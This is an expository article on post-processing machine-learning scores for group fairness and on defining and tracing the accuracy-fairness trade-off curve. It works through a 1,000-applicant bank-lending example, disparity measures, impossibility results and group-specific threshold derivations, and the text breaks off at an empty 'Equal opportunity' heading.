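# Post-processing for group fairness and the accuracy-fairness trade-off curve: definition and estimation

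## Scores, thresholds, groups and measures of disparity

In machine learning fairness, post-processing means changing the decisions based on a model's output without changing the model. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use models to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan, suit a job, have a disease or commit another offence, and then act on the estimate. Group fairness concerns how those decisions differ across groups such as races or sexes, and the characteristic that defines the groups is called the sensitive attribute. Reducing the difference between groups usually lowers accuracy. The model's trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, plots the highest accuracy that its output allows for each size of the remaining difference. The curve depends on how a decision, an error and a disparity are defined.

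### From a score to a decision

A score is a model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that a person has the outcome of interest. For a lender that outcome is repayment. The lender still has to turn a 0.63 into a yes or a no, and the usual device is a threshold: everyone whose score reaches it gets the loan, and nobody else does. Write $S$ for the score, $Y=1$ for an applicant who repays ($Y=0$ for one who does not) and $D=1$ for a loan granted. A threshold rule with cut-off $t$ is then

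$$D = 1 \ \text{ if } S \ge t, \qquad D = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose the scores are calibrated, meaning that they are accurate probabilities, so that 60% of the people who score 0.6 repay. Granting a loan to an applicant with score $s$ is the right decision with probability $s$, and refusing is right with probability $1-s$, so granting is more likely to be right exactly when $s > 0.5$. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that turn out right, is the average of these probabilities, so a lender maximises it by applying a cut-off of 0.5 to everyone. Reversing the decision for one applicant lowers the expected number of correct decisions by $|2s-1|$. This loss is 0.2 for someone who scores 0.4 or 0.6, but 0.6 for someone who scores 0.2 or 0.8, so changing decisions close to the cut-off reduces accuracy least.

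All of this depends on calibration. If only 45% of the people who score 0.6 repay, the lender should refuse them, even though their score is above 0.5. And if the scores run too high for only one group, a single cut-off of 0.5 can reduce accuracy, even when fairness isn't a goal. Ordinary training often produces scores that are close to calibrated. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to predict income from US census survey data. Its scores were nearly calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for men and women, without any fairness step. They expect calibration within groups wherever the model can detect group membership, from a recorded attribute or from other features, and generally expect it to fail where the model cannot.

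The figure of 0.5 also depends on treating both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, derive the threshold for any payoffs. Let $u_{dy}$ be what the decision-maker gains from decision $d$ when the outcome is $y$. The best threshold is

$$t^{*} = \frac{u_{00}-u_{10}}{(u_{00}-u_{10})+(u_{11}-u_{01})}.$$

The numerator is what the lender loses by granting a loan to someone who will not repay it, and the other term in the denominator is what the lender gains by granting one to someone who will, both compared with refusing. If the two amounts are equal, the threshold is 0.5. In a credit-scoring illustration, Barocas and colleagues suppose that a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns, which raises the threshold to 6/7, or about 0.86. Anyone who reports accuracy is in effect treating the two amounts as equal, which may not suit the business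 in question.

### One bank and 1,000 applicants

A bank has 1,000 loan applicants, 600 in group A and 400 in group B. Its model gives each applicant a score of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The scores are calibrated in both groups, so the number of people who repay at each score is the number of people with that score multiplied by the score.

| Score | Group A: applicants | Group A: would repay | Group B: applicants | Group B: would repay |
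|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90 | 18 | 220 | 44 |
| 0.4 | 150 | 60 | 60 | 24 |
| 0.6 | 210 | 126 | 80 | 48 |
| 0.8 | 150 | 120 | 40 | 32 |
| All | 600 | 324 | 400 | 148 |

In group A, 54% of applicants would repay, and in group B, 37% would. This share is the group's outcome rate, often called the base rate or prevalence in the literature.

The bank accepts everyone who scores 0.6 or above, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5 because nobody scores between 0.4 and 0.6. It makes 480 loans, of which 326 are repaid, and 374 of the 520 people it rejects would have defaulted. That makes 700 correct decisions, or 70.0% accuracy, and no other decision rule based on these scores is more accurate on average. Accepting the people who score 0.4 as well would lower accuracy to 65.8%, and accepting only those who score 0.8 would lower it to 64.2%.

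The bank applied the same cut-off to everyone without using group membership, but it accepted 60% of group A and 30% of group B. This is because more than half of group B has a score of 0.2, compared with 15% of group A (see the table). Removing the sensitive attribute from the model's inputs would probably not help, because other features usually allow a model to predict it, as Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) observe in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

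### Error rates and the three gaps

Acceptance rates take no account of who would have repaid. Two error rates do. The true positive rate (TPR) of a group is the share accepted among its members who have the outcome, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share accepted among those who do not. With $G$ for the group,

$$\mathrm{TPR}_g = P(D=1 \mid Y=1, G=g), \qquad \mathrm{FPR}_g = P(D=1 \mid Y=0, G=g).$$

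Who is harmed by a false positive depends on which outcome is labelled positive. In lending, "positive" means acceptance, which the applicant wants. In criminal justice, the positive class is usually the people who reoffend, so a false positive is someone a tool wrongly marks as dangerous.

For the bank's rule the rates are as follows.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, of all applicants | 360 of 600 (60.0%) | 120 of 400 (30.0%) | 30.0 |
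| Accepted, of those who would repay (TPR) | 246 of 324 (75.9%) | 80 of 148 (54.1%) | 21.9 |
| Accepted, of those who would not repay (FPR) | 114 of 276 (41.3%) | 40 of 252 (15.9%) | 25.4 |

A disparity is a number that measures how far a decision rule is from treating the groups equally, with 0 for equality by the chosen measure. The demographic parity gap compares acceptance rates:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{DP}} = \left| P(D=1 \mid G=A) - P(D=1 \mid G=B) \right| = 30.0 \text{ points.}$$

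Demographic parity ignores the outcome $Y$. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to an open-source Python library, considers this reasonable when the records may misrepresent the world, or when they may accurately describe an unjust state of affairs. Hardt and colleagues raise two objections. A lender can satisfy the measure by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each. The measure also rules out perfect prediction whenever outcome rates differ between groups. A bank that could foresee every repayment would accept 54% of group A and 37% of group B, which is a demographic parity gap of 17 points.

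Their alternative is to compare people who have the same outcome. The equal opportunity gap looks only at those who would repay:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{EOpp}} = \left| \mathrm{TPR}_A - \mathrm{TPR}_B \right| = 21.9 \text{ points.}$$

A gap of zero means that a creditworthy applicant has the same chance of a loan in either group. What happens to those who would default does not enter into it. The equalized odds gap brings them in by taking the larger of the two differences in error rates:

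$$\Delta_{\mathrm{EO}} = \max\left\{ \left|\mathrm{TPR}_A - \mathrm{TPR}_B\right|,\ \left|\mathrm{FPR}_A - \mathrm{FPR}_B\right| \right\} = 25.4 \text{ points.}$$

Fairlearn computes it this way, and so do Cruz and Hardt (2023) in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, a large experimental comparison of fairness methods. With more than two groups, each difference is the highest rate minus the lowest. The Alan Turing Institute's *Average Odds Difference* instead describes a measure that averages the two differences, which would give the bank's rule a score of 23.7. The same decisions can therefore appear at different points on two published curves, so a reader comparing the curves should check the formula before drawing conclusions about the methods.

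Ratios also cause confusion. Group B's acceptance rate is half of group A's, far below the 80% that people often cite as a legal test of fairness. Fairlearn warns against using the figure this way because the "four-fifths rule" is part of US federal employment regulation, where it helps establish an initial case of discrimination but does not prove discrimination on its own.

Both measures of unequal error rates rely on the recorded outcome being a fair indicator of merit. If past discrimination affected who repaid, or who was recorded as having repaid, a gap of zero reflects that distortion. Barocas and colleagues also report the objection that the best possible predictor generally has unequal error rates when outcome rates differ between groups, so a decision-maker who equalises them does worse for some group than necessary. They reply that unequal error rates show who bears the burden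 of the mistakes, and that measuring them gives the decision-maker a reason to collect better data. This reply is reasonable, but it supports measuring the gap more than forcing it to zero.

### Measures that exclude one another

When outcome rates differ between groups, a decision-maker cannot in general satisfy every measure at once. The conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds takes one line of arithmetic. If $p_g$ is the outcome rate of group $g$, its acceptance rate is a weighted average of its two error rates:

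$$P(D=1 \mid G=g) = p_g\,\mathrm{TPR}_g + (1-p_g)\,\mathrm{FPR}_g.$$

Group A's acceptance rate is 0.54 × 0.759 + 0.46 × 0.413 = 0.60. If the bank gives both groups the same TPR and the same FPR, their acceptance rates still differ by $(0.54-0.37)(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})$. This difference is zero only if TPR equals FPR, in which case the bank's decisions within each group are unrelated to who will repay. Because acceptance rates depend on outcome rates, *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) shows that if outcome rates change after deployment while error rates stay the same, the demographic parity gap can change even though the equalized odds gap does not.

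Another conflict became famous through COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool marked black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the maker, answered that a high-risk label meant the same thing for both races: among people so labelled, similar shares went on to reoffend. This property is predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings go together. Writing PPV for the share of positive decisions that prove correct, she derived

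$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot \mathrm{TPR}.$$

If PPV is the same in two groups and $p$ is not, TPR and FPR cannot both be the same. In Chouldechova's data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The bank example is similar. Of the loans the bank makes, 68.3% are repaid in group A and 66.7% in group B, which is close to predictive parity, but the false positive rates are 41.3% and 15.9%.

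Better scores do not remove the difficulty unless they are perfect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that calibrated scores can have equal averages across groups, both among people with the outcome and among people without it, only if the groups have equal outcome rates or the scores predict perfectly. The bank's scores are exactly calibrated, but the average score of people who repay is 0.61 in group A and 0.49 in group B. These results take people's behaviour as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) argues that a decision-maker who can also adjust the stakes of the decision, and so change how people behave, can achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity.

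### Changing the data, the training or the decisions

Methods for reducing the gap in a chosen measure can act at three stages. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for instance by resampling past loan records or transforming the features until they no longer reveal the group. In-processing changes the training, typically by adding a fairness constraint to the optimisation problem. Post-processing changes only the rule that turns scores into decisions. The bank would keep every score in its table but choose again which applicants get a loan at each score.

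The choice between pre-, in- and post-processing often depends on access to the data and the training pipeline. According to Barocas and colleagues, in-processing can in principle give the best results because the algorithm takes the fairness criterion into account as it optimises, but it requires the raw data and control of training. Post-processing works on any model that produces a score, and may be the only option for an organisation that has bought its model from a supplier. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) constructs a method of each kind to recover the same optimal fair classifier, but whether the methods do equally well on real data has to be tested. Post-processing was the least used of the three among the GitHub projects in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025),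 at 17.2%, compared with 44.8% for in-processing and 37.9% for pre-processing.

In 2016, Hardt and colleagues showed how to choose thresholds for each group on any trained score, randomising where necessary, so that error rates match across groups at the least possible loss. Robert Thorndike had already proposed group-specific thresholds for educational tests in 1971, to match each group's acceptance rate to its success rate.

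Besides thresholds, *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes reject-option methods, which change decisions only for people whose scores fall inside a band around the cut-off. At the bank, a band from 0.4 to 0.6 would include 500 of the 1,000 applicants. Changing the decision for any of them would lose 0.2 of a correct decision on average, less than for any other applicant.

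The usual objection to separate thresholds is that they use group membership openly. A lender may approve an applicant from one group and refuse an applicant from the other with the same score, and Wilms and Heitz note that the law may forbid this. A rule is attribute-aware if it uses the person's group and attribute-blind if it does not receive it. The same model can have different trade-off curves under the two kinds of rule.

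## Defining the trade-off curve of a fixed predictor

### Achievable pairs and dominance

The curve depends on which rules the decision-maker may use. If the bank may use group membership, a rule is a list of eight acceptance probabilities $d_{g,s}$, one for each score $s$ in each group $g$. The current rule sets the probability to 1 for scores of 0.6 and 0.8 and to 0 for the rest. A probability between 0 and 1 means that the bank accepts applicants with that score and group at random, with that probability. If the bank may not use group membership, it chooses only four probabilities, one for each score.

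Pichler, Romanelli and Piantanida (2025), in *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness*, define which pairs of values are achievable by post-processing a trained model. In terms of accuracy, the pair $(\delta, \psi)$ is achievable if some post-processing rule has a disparity of at most $\delta$ and an accuracy of at least $\psi$. The achievable set therefore includes every pair worse than one that a rule attains, so the interesting part is its edge.

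One rule dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and fairness and strictly better on one of them. If the bank raises the cut-off to 0.8 for everyone, it accepts 25% of group A and 10% of group B, so the demographic parity gap falls from 30 points to 15 and accuracy falls to 64.2%. If it instead keeps group A's cut-off and lowers group B's to 0.4, the gap is also 15 points but accuracy is 68.8%, so the second rule dominates the first. The trade-off curve is the set of accuracy and gap pairs achieved by rules that no other rule dominates.

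For the bank and the demographic parity gap, the curve has three corners, with straight lines between them.

| Rule | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Gap in points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule | 60% | 30% | 30 | 70.0% |
| Also accept everyone in group B who scores 0.4 | 60% | 45% | 15 | 68.8% |
| Also refuse 90 of the 210 people in group A who score 0.6, by lot | 45% | 45% | 0 | 67.0% |

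In either group, the bank loses at least 0.2 of a correct decision for each decision it changes. One more loan in group B closes the gap by 0.25 points, because the group has 400 members, while one fewer loan in group A closes it by only 0.17 points. The bank therefore starts with group B. After 60 loans, the only people left to accept there score 0.2, and accepting each of them loses 0.6 of a correct decision, so the bank now loses less accuracy per point of gap by refusing people in group A. The accuracy lost per unit of disparity removed, $\lambda$, is 0.08 points of accuracy per point of gap on the first stretch and 0.12 on the second.

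### Three ways to pick out a point

A regulator might set a limit on the gap, and a bank might set a limit on the accuracy it will give up. Someone who has already decided what a point of disparity is worth could combine the two into one number. With $\Delta(d)$ for the disparity of rule $d$, the three problems are

$$F(\delta) = \max_d \ \mathrm{Acc}(d) \ \text{ subject to } \ \Delta(d) \le \delta,$$

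$$\min_d \ \Delta(d) \ \text{ subject to } \ \mathrm{Acc}(d) \ge \psi,$$

$$\max_d \ \mathrm{Acc}(d) - \lambda\,\Delta(d).$$

The two constrained problems have the same solutions wherever $F$ is strictly increasing. Suppose some rule reached accuracy $\psi = F(\delta)$ with a disparity smaller than $\delta$. Then $F$ would be at least $\psi$ at that smaller disparity, so it would not be strictly increasing. At the bank, the best accuracy with a gap of at most 15 points is 68.8%, and the smallest gap with an accuracy of at least 68.8% is 15 points.

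Outside that range, the problems can have bad solutions. For example, if the bank minimises the gap subject to an accuracy of at least 50%, refusing every applicant is a solution, because it has a gap of zero and is right about the 52.8% who would default. The rule in the last row of the table is an equally valid solution, with a gap of zero and an accuracy of 67.0%. To avoid this, the bank can add a second step that maximises accuracy among the rules with the smallest gap. Similarly, when the gap limit is very loose and several rules tie for the highest accuracy, the solution can have a larger gap than necessary.

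Any rule that maximises the weighted sum for some $\lambda > 0$ lies on the curve, because a rule that dominated it would have a higher sum. Conversely, every rule on the curve maximises the sum for some $\lambda$ only if the curve is concave, meaning that each further point of disparity removed lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. The bank's curve is concave, and a $\lambda$ below 0.08 selects the current rule, one between 0.08 and 0.12 selects the middle row, and one above 0.12 selects parity. At exactly 0.08 or 0.12, all the points on one of the two straight stretches tie, so an analyst who tries a hundred values of $\lambda$ will probably find only the three corners. If the regulator allows a gap of 10 points, the bank has to solve the constrained problem, which gives an accuracy of 68.2%.

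### Why lotteries make the set convex

Take two rules, $d$ and $d'$, and for each applicant use $d$ with probability $\alpha$ and $d'$ otherwise. The accuracy of this mixture is the weighted average of the two accuracies. Each group's acceptance rate is also a weighted average, and so is the signed difference $\gamma$ between the groups' rates. For the absolute difference, the triangle inequality gives

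$$\left|\alpha\gamma + (1-\alpha)\gamma'\right| \ \le\ \alpha|\gamma| + (1-\alpha)|\gamma'|.$$

The mixture's gap is therefore no larger than the average of the two gaps. Any point on the line between two achievable pairs is then also achievable, so the set is convex and $F$ is concave.

The argument holds whenever the rates being compared are linear in the acceptance probabilities. True and false positive rates are linear because their denominators, the numbers of people in the group who would and would not repay, do not depend on the bank's decisions. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the differences between groups in these two rates, and it is convex because the larger of two convex functions is convex. Pichler and colleagues can therefore find the lowest error at a given disparity with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that software solves quickly. For the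 bank, the program has eight unknowns.

Without lotteries the bank does much worse. With one cut-off per group, it can bring the gap below 5 points only by accepting everyone or no one, and the better of those is 52.8% accurate. This is partly because its model produces only four scores. If the scores took thousands of values, the bank could place a cut-off between almost any two applicants, and lotteries would matter much less for the demographic parity gap.

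### What goes wrong with ratios

Predictive parity compares repayment rates among accepted applicants, so its denominator, the number of loans the bank makes, depends on the rule. In *FACT*, a diagnostic for fairness trade-offs, Kim, Chen and Talwalkar (2020) classify demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds as linear in each group's counts of correct and incorrect decisions, and predictive parity as quadratic.

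The mixing argument then fails. If the bank lends only to people who score 0.8, borrowers repay 80% of the loans in both groups. If it lends only to people who score 0.2, they repay 20% in both. Neither rule has a predictive parity gap. But if the bank tosses a coin for each applicant to decide which rule to apply, borrowers repay 57.5% of the loans in group A and 29.2% in group B, because group B has far more people who score 0.2. The mixture therefore has a gap of about 28 points.

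Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, get around this by fixing the level that the groups should share. Let $U_g$ be the share of group $g$ who receive a loan and repay it, and $V_g$ the share who receive one. The ratios $U_g/V_g$ differ by at most $\delta$ exactly when some central value $q$ lies within $\delta/2$ of each of them. Multiplying out gives

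$$\left(q - \tfrac{\delta}{2}\right)V_g \ \le\ U_g \ \le\ \left(q + \tfrac{\delta}{2}\right)V_g,$$

which is linear once $q$ is fixed. They solve a linear program for each $q$ on a grid and keep the best answer. They also keep $V_g$ above a small positive number, because the ratio is undefined for a group that receives no loans and unstable for one that receives very few.

### One predictor, a model class, the whole population

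In published plots, "Pareto frontier" refers to at least three different curves. The curve of a fixed predictor covers the rules obtainable from one model's scores. The curve of a model class covers the rules obtainable from any model of a certain kind, such as any neural network with a given architecture. The population curve covers every possible rule based on the recorded features. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) define this last curve for accuracy and the demographic parity gap in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*.

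Write $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$ for these sets of rules. If the fixed predictor belongs to the class, and the models in the class use only the recorded features, then $R_1 \subseteq R_2 \subseteq R_3$. Let $F_i(\delta)$ be the highest accuracy in $R_i$ at a disparity of at most $\delta$. A maximum over a larger set cannot be lower, so

$$F_1(\delta) \le F_2(\delta) \le F_3(\delta) \quad \text{for every } \delta.$$

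The bank's scores are perfectly calibrated, but that doesn't guarantee that the bank is on the population curve. Suppose the application forms contain a detail that the model doesn't use, and that this detail would split the 60 people in group B who score 0.4 into 20 who repay with probability 0.8 and 40 who repay with probability 0.2. The old score of 0.4 is still correct on average. With the new information, the bank's most accurate rule is right 71.2% of the time with a gap of 25 points, both better than before. Its best accuracy under parity also rises, from 67.0% to 68.2%.

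When rules may use group membership, post-processing the Bayes-optimal score is enough to reach the population curve. This score is the true probability of the outcome given everything observed about the person. Wilms and Heitz show that a rule's accuracy and the three gaps depend only on the share of each group that it accepts at each value of this probability, however many features the rule uses, and that post-processing the score can reproduce any such shares.

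The nesting can fail for several reasons:

- **The class excludes post-processed rules.** Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, define the class curve as the smallest disparity that any single classifier in the class attains at a given accuracy. If those classifiers do not take group membership as an input, a fixed model with a separate threshold for each group is not in the class, and it can lie above the class curve.
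- **The rules have different information.** An attribute-aware curve for one model can pass a population curve that someone computed for attribute-blind rules.
- **The data differ.** The inequalities hold for one population or one sample. Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, point out that some combinations of error rates are attainable on the test data but not on the training data, so a curve that an analyst optimised on one is no bound for rules tuned on the other.

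The term "model-specific" is used inconsistently. Kim and colleagues use it for a curve obtained by post-processing one trained classifier, while Chai and colleagues use it for a curve covering every fairness method applied to one architecture, which is a model class. Chai and colleagues report that several methods went beyond the older frontiers in their experiments on income, reoffending and face-image data. This is expected from the nesting, since a retrained model need not stay within the limits of the original one. They propose instead an upper bound, computed from limits on accuracy overall and within each group. Because they don't exhibit a model that attains this bound, its near-flatness for equalized odds is only weak evidence that equalized odds can be satisfied with little loss of accuracy.

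The trade-off curve is also worse if post-processing uses only the model's yes-or-no decisions. Kim and colleagues adjust a classifier by reversing some of its decisions at random. Chai and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the scores, also choosing the thresholds gives strictly higher accuracy at the same equalized odds gap. In the bank example, if the bank knew only which applicants had scored above the cut-off, the most accurate way to reach demographic parity would be to accept 120 of group B's 280 rejected applicants at random, and most of those 280 score 0.2. Accuracy would be 63.8%, compared with 67.0% if the bank used the scores.

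### Changing the axes

The gap between groups can be measured as a difference or a ratio, and the choice can change which rule looks fairer. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 for everyone halves the difference in acceptance rates, from 30 points to 15, but lowers the ratio of group B's acceptance rate to group A's from 0.5 to 0.4.

Measuring fairness by the ratio of the groups' rates also changes the shape of the curve. Requiring group B's rate to be at least 80% of group A's is a linear constraint, so a linear program can find the best accuracy, which is 68.35% at the bank. But the bank's curve bends inwards between ratios of 0.75 and 1, and this point lies slightly below the straight line joining the ends of that stretch, so no weight on the ratio would select it.

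With more than two groups, measuring the largest gap between any two groups preserves convexity but ignores the rates in between. Acceptance rates of 60%, 45% and 30% have the same gap as rates of 60%, 30% and 30%. Splitting a group can also widen the gap. If group B consists of two halves with acceptance rates of 45% and 15%, the current rule's gap is 45 points instead of 30. A merged group's rate is an average of its parts' rates, so splitting groups can never raise the curve if the set of permitted rules stays the same.

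Wilms and Heitz also allow measures that are not about equality. One option, after the philosopher John Rawls, is to maximise the position of the worst-off group. If the vertical axis were the lower of the two acceptance rates, the rule with no gap would no longer be on the bank's curve. It accepts 45% of group B, the same share as the middle row of the table, but is less accurate because it turns away people in group A. Refusing those 90 people counts as an improvement if the measure is the gap, but not if it is the lower acceptance rate.

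Acceptance may not be the right thing to compare. Pichler and colleagues simulate loans to two groups that are equally likely to qualify, but one group asks for $50,000 more on average. Their classifier is right 83.3% of the time. Post-processing it for equalized odds lowers accuracy to about 79.5% and leaves a difference of $25,384 in average funding between the groups. Constraining the funding difference directly removes it and lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point.

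Measuring performance by accuracy is also a choice. Suppose that a bad loan costs the bank three times what a good loan earns. The current rule, the most accurate one, then loses money, because its 154 bad loans lose more than its 326 good loans earn. The most profitable rule accepts only people who score 0.8 and earns as much as 38 good loans. Its gap is 15 points, so the curve of profit against disparity starts at 15 points instead of 30. The most profitable way to close the gap is to refuse 90 of the 150 people in group A who score 0.8, after which the bank accepts 10% of each group. With the same model, applicants and fairness measure, a bank that maximized accuracy under parity would accept 45% of each group.

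### Plotting one group's error against the other's

Economists often draw a different picture. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, put the error of one group on the horizontal axis and the error of the other on the vertical axis, where a group's error is the average loss for its members. With errors $e_r$ and $e_b$ for a red and a blue group, a rule is better than another only if

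$$e_r \le e_r', \qquad e_b \le e_b', \qquad |e_r - e_b| \le |e_r' - e_b'|,$$

with at least one strict inequality. The frontier is the set of feasible error pairs that no other feasible pair beats in this sense. The feasible set is convex, again because of lotteries.

An accuracy-disparity plot combines the two groups' errors into one overall error, weighted by group size. The group-error plot keeps them separate, so it leaves more rules unranked. Suppose that 80% of people are red and the rest are blue. One rule has errors of 10% for red and 30% for blue, and another has 30% for red and 10% for blue. Both have a gap of 20 points, but the overall error is 14% for the first rule and 26% for the second, so the first dominates on the accuracy-disparity plot, while neither dominates on the group-error plot. If a rule does worse than another on all three of the economists' conditions, it also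 does worse on overall error and the error gap. Every point on the curve of accuracy against the error gap therefore belongs to the group-error frontier, but the frontier can also include points that are not on the curve.

The shape of the frontier depends on what Liang and colleagues call group balance. The inputs are balanced if each group has the lower error under its own best rule, and skewed if the same group has the lower error under both rules. In the balanced case, the frontier runs between the two groups' best points, and moving along it lowers one group's error while raising the other's. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) traces it by minimising $\lambda e_r + (1-\lambda)e_b$ for each $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, where $\lambda$ is a weight on the red group, not the price of parity. In the skewed case, the frontier has an extra stretch on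 which both errors rise while the gap shrinks, and a weighted sum recovers this stretch only with an added penalty on $|e_r - e_b|$. Liang and colleagues prove that varying the weights and the penalty recovers the whole frontier. The set of achievable error pairs is convex, so its supporting lines also describe it completely. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) uses this to estimate it from data.

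In their published version, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) conclude that reducing accuracy for both groups for the sake of fairness is justified if and only if the inputs are skewed. "Justified" here means only that someone whose preferences respect the three conditions could want it. This is a weak sense of the word, as the bank example shows. The bank's current rule is wrong about 32% of group A and 27% of group B, so by this measure group B is better off, despite having half the acceptance rate. If the bank may use group membership, moving along the frontier keeps group A's error at 32% and raises group B's until it is also 32%, which adds 20 mistakes in group B and benefits no one in group A. If the bank may not use group membership, it can equalise the errors with the smallest loss of accuracy by lending to a random 21% of the applicants who score 0.2, which brings both groups' error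 to 33.9%.

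## Tracing the curve when decisions may use group membership

A decision-maker who may use group membership can trace the whole demographic parity curve by varying one number, the weight $\lambda$ placed on parity. For each $\lambda$, the best rule has one threshold per group, and a short derivation gives both.

### Deriving the two thresholds

Let $\pi_g$ be the share of applicants who belong to group $g$. At the bank, $\pi_A = 0.6$ and $\pi_B = 0.4$. Let $d_g(s)$ be the probability that the bank accepts someone from group $g$ with score $s$. If the scores are calibrated, accepting that person instead of refusing changes the expected number of correct decisions by $2s-1$. Write $\mathrm{Acc}_0$ for the accuracy of refusing everyone. The accuracy of any other rule is then

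$$\mathrm{Acc}(d) = \mathrm{Acc}_0 + \sum_g \pi_g\, E\left[(2S-1)\,d_g(S) \mid G=g\right].$$

The signed gap is $\gamma(d) = E[d_A(S)\mid A] - E[d_B(S)\mid B]$, which is positive as long as group A has the higher acceptance rate. The bank wants the highest accuracy with a gap of at most $\delta$. The Lagrangian method replaces that limit with a charge of $\lambda$ per unit of gap, and then looks for the charge at which the limit holds. Subtracting $\lambda\gamma(d)$ and collecting terms gives

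$$\mathrm{Acc}_0 + \pi_A E\left[\left(2S-1-\tfrac{\lambda}{\pi_A}\right)d_A(S)\,\Big|\,A\right] + \pi_B E\left[\left(2S-1+\tfrac{\lambda}{\pi_B}\right)d_B(S)\,\Big|\,B\right].$$

Each acceptance probability now appears only once, so the bank can consider each score in each group separately. It should accept when the inner bracket is positive and refuse when it is negative. Solving for the score gives

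$$t_A = \frac12 + \frac{\lambda}{2\pi_A}, \qquad t_B = \frac12 - \frac{\lambda}{2\pi_B}.$$

The smaller group's threshold moves further, because each decision there closes more of the gap and is worth a larger loss of accuracy.

The derivation penalizes the signed gap, whereas the curve uses the absolute gap. This makes no difference while group A is ahead, because the optimal rule's two gaps are then equal and any competing rule's absolute gap is at least as large as its signed gap. A rule that is optimal under the signed penalty is therefore also optimal under the absolute one. The bank must stop raising $\lambda$ when the gap reaches zero, because beyond that point it would be giving up accuracy to put group B ahead.

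It is also easy to see that $\lambda$ is the slope of the curve. Suppose the thresholds for some $\lambda$ produce a gap of $\delta$. No rule does better on accuracy minus $\lambda$ times the gap, so the best accuracy at any other gap $\delta'$ satisfies

$$F(\delta') \le F(\delta) + \lambda(\delta'-\delta).$$

The right-hand side is a straight line of slope $\lambda$ that touches the curve at $\delta$ and never falls below it. At a corner of the curve, there are several such lines.

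Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved in 2017 that the best exactly fair rule uses group-specific thresholds, but they did not give the thresholds' values. In *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022), Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng derived the thresholds for any permitted gap using the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which identifies the test most likely to detect an effect at a given false-alarm rate. That test flags the observations that add most to detection per unit of false alarm. Similarly, the bank should change the decisions that reduce the gap most per unit of accuracy lost.

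### The bank's price list

Reversing the decision for one person in group $g$ with score $s$ lowers expected accuracy by $|2s-1|/n$ and moves the group's acceptance rate by $1/(\pi_g n)$. The accuracy lost per unit of gap closed is therefore $\pi_g|2s-1|$. The bank can narrow the gap by changing four kinds of decision.

| Change | People | Price $\lambda$ | Gap closed if the bank changes all of them |
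|---|---|---|---|
| Accept group B at 0.4 | 60 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 15 points |
| Refuse group A at 0.6 | 210 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 35 points |
| Accept group B at 0.2 | 220 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 55 points |
| Refuse group A at 0.8 | 150 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 25 points |

The bank works down the list until its 30-point gap is closed, using everyone in the first row and 90 of the 210 people in the second. The two steps lower accuracy by 1.2 and 1.8 points, which gives the corners found earlier, at 68.8% and 67.0%.

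The threshold formulas give the same answer. At $\lambda = 0.05$ the thresholds are 0.542 for group A and 0.438 for group B, and since nobody scores between 0.4 and 0.6, no decision changes. Group B's threshold reaches 0.4 at $\lambda = 0.08$, and group A's reaches 0.6 at $\lambda = 0.12$. At $\lambda = 0.13$ group A's threshold is 0.608, so the bank refuses all 210 people in group A who score 0.6. Group A's acceptance rate drops to 25%, 20 percentage points below group B's.

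So no pair of fixed thresholds on this path gives parity. At $\lambda = 0.12$ the bracket for those 210 people is zero, so the gap limit determines how many of them the bank accepts. For parity, the bank accepts 120 of the 210 at random, which gives each a 4/7 chance. This is why the theorem of Zeng and colleagues has a separate term for people exactly at the threshold. The term matters whenever many people share a score, as with credit grades, a single decision tree with few leaves, or scores rounded by a supplier.

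The same method works for a bank that maximises profit instead of accuracy. If a bad loan costs three times what a good one earns, as in the earlier case, a loan to someone with score $s$ earns $s - 3(1-s) = 4s-3$ on average, in units of one good loan's profit. The thresholds become $0.75 + \lambda/(4\pi_A)$ for group A and $0.75 - \lambda/(4\pi_B)$ for group B. At $\lambda = 0.12$, group A's threshold rises to 0.8 and group B's falls to 0.675, which still excludes people who score 0.6. The bank therefore closes the gap only by refusing people in group A.

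### Equal opportunity

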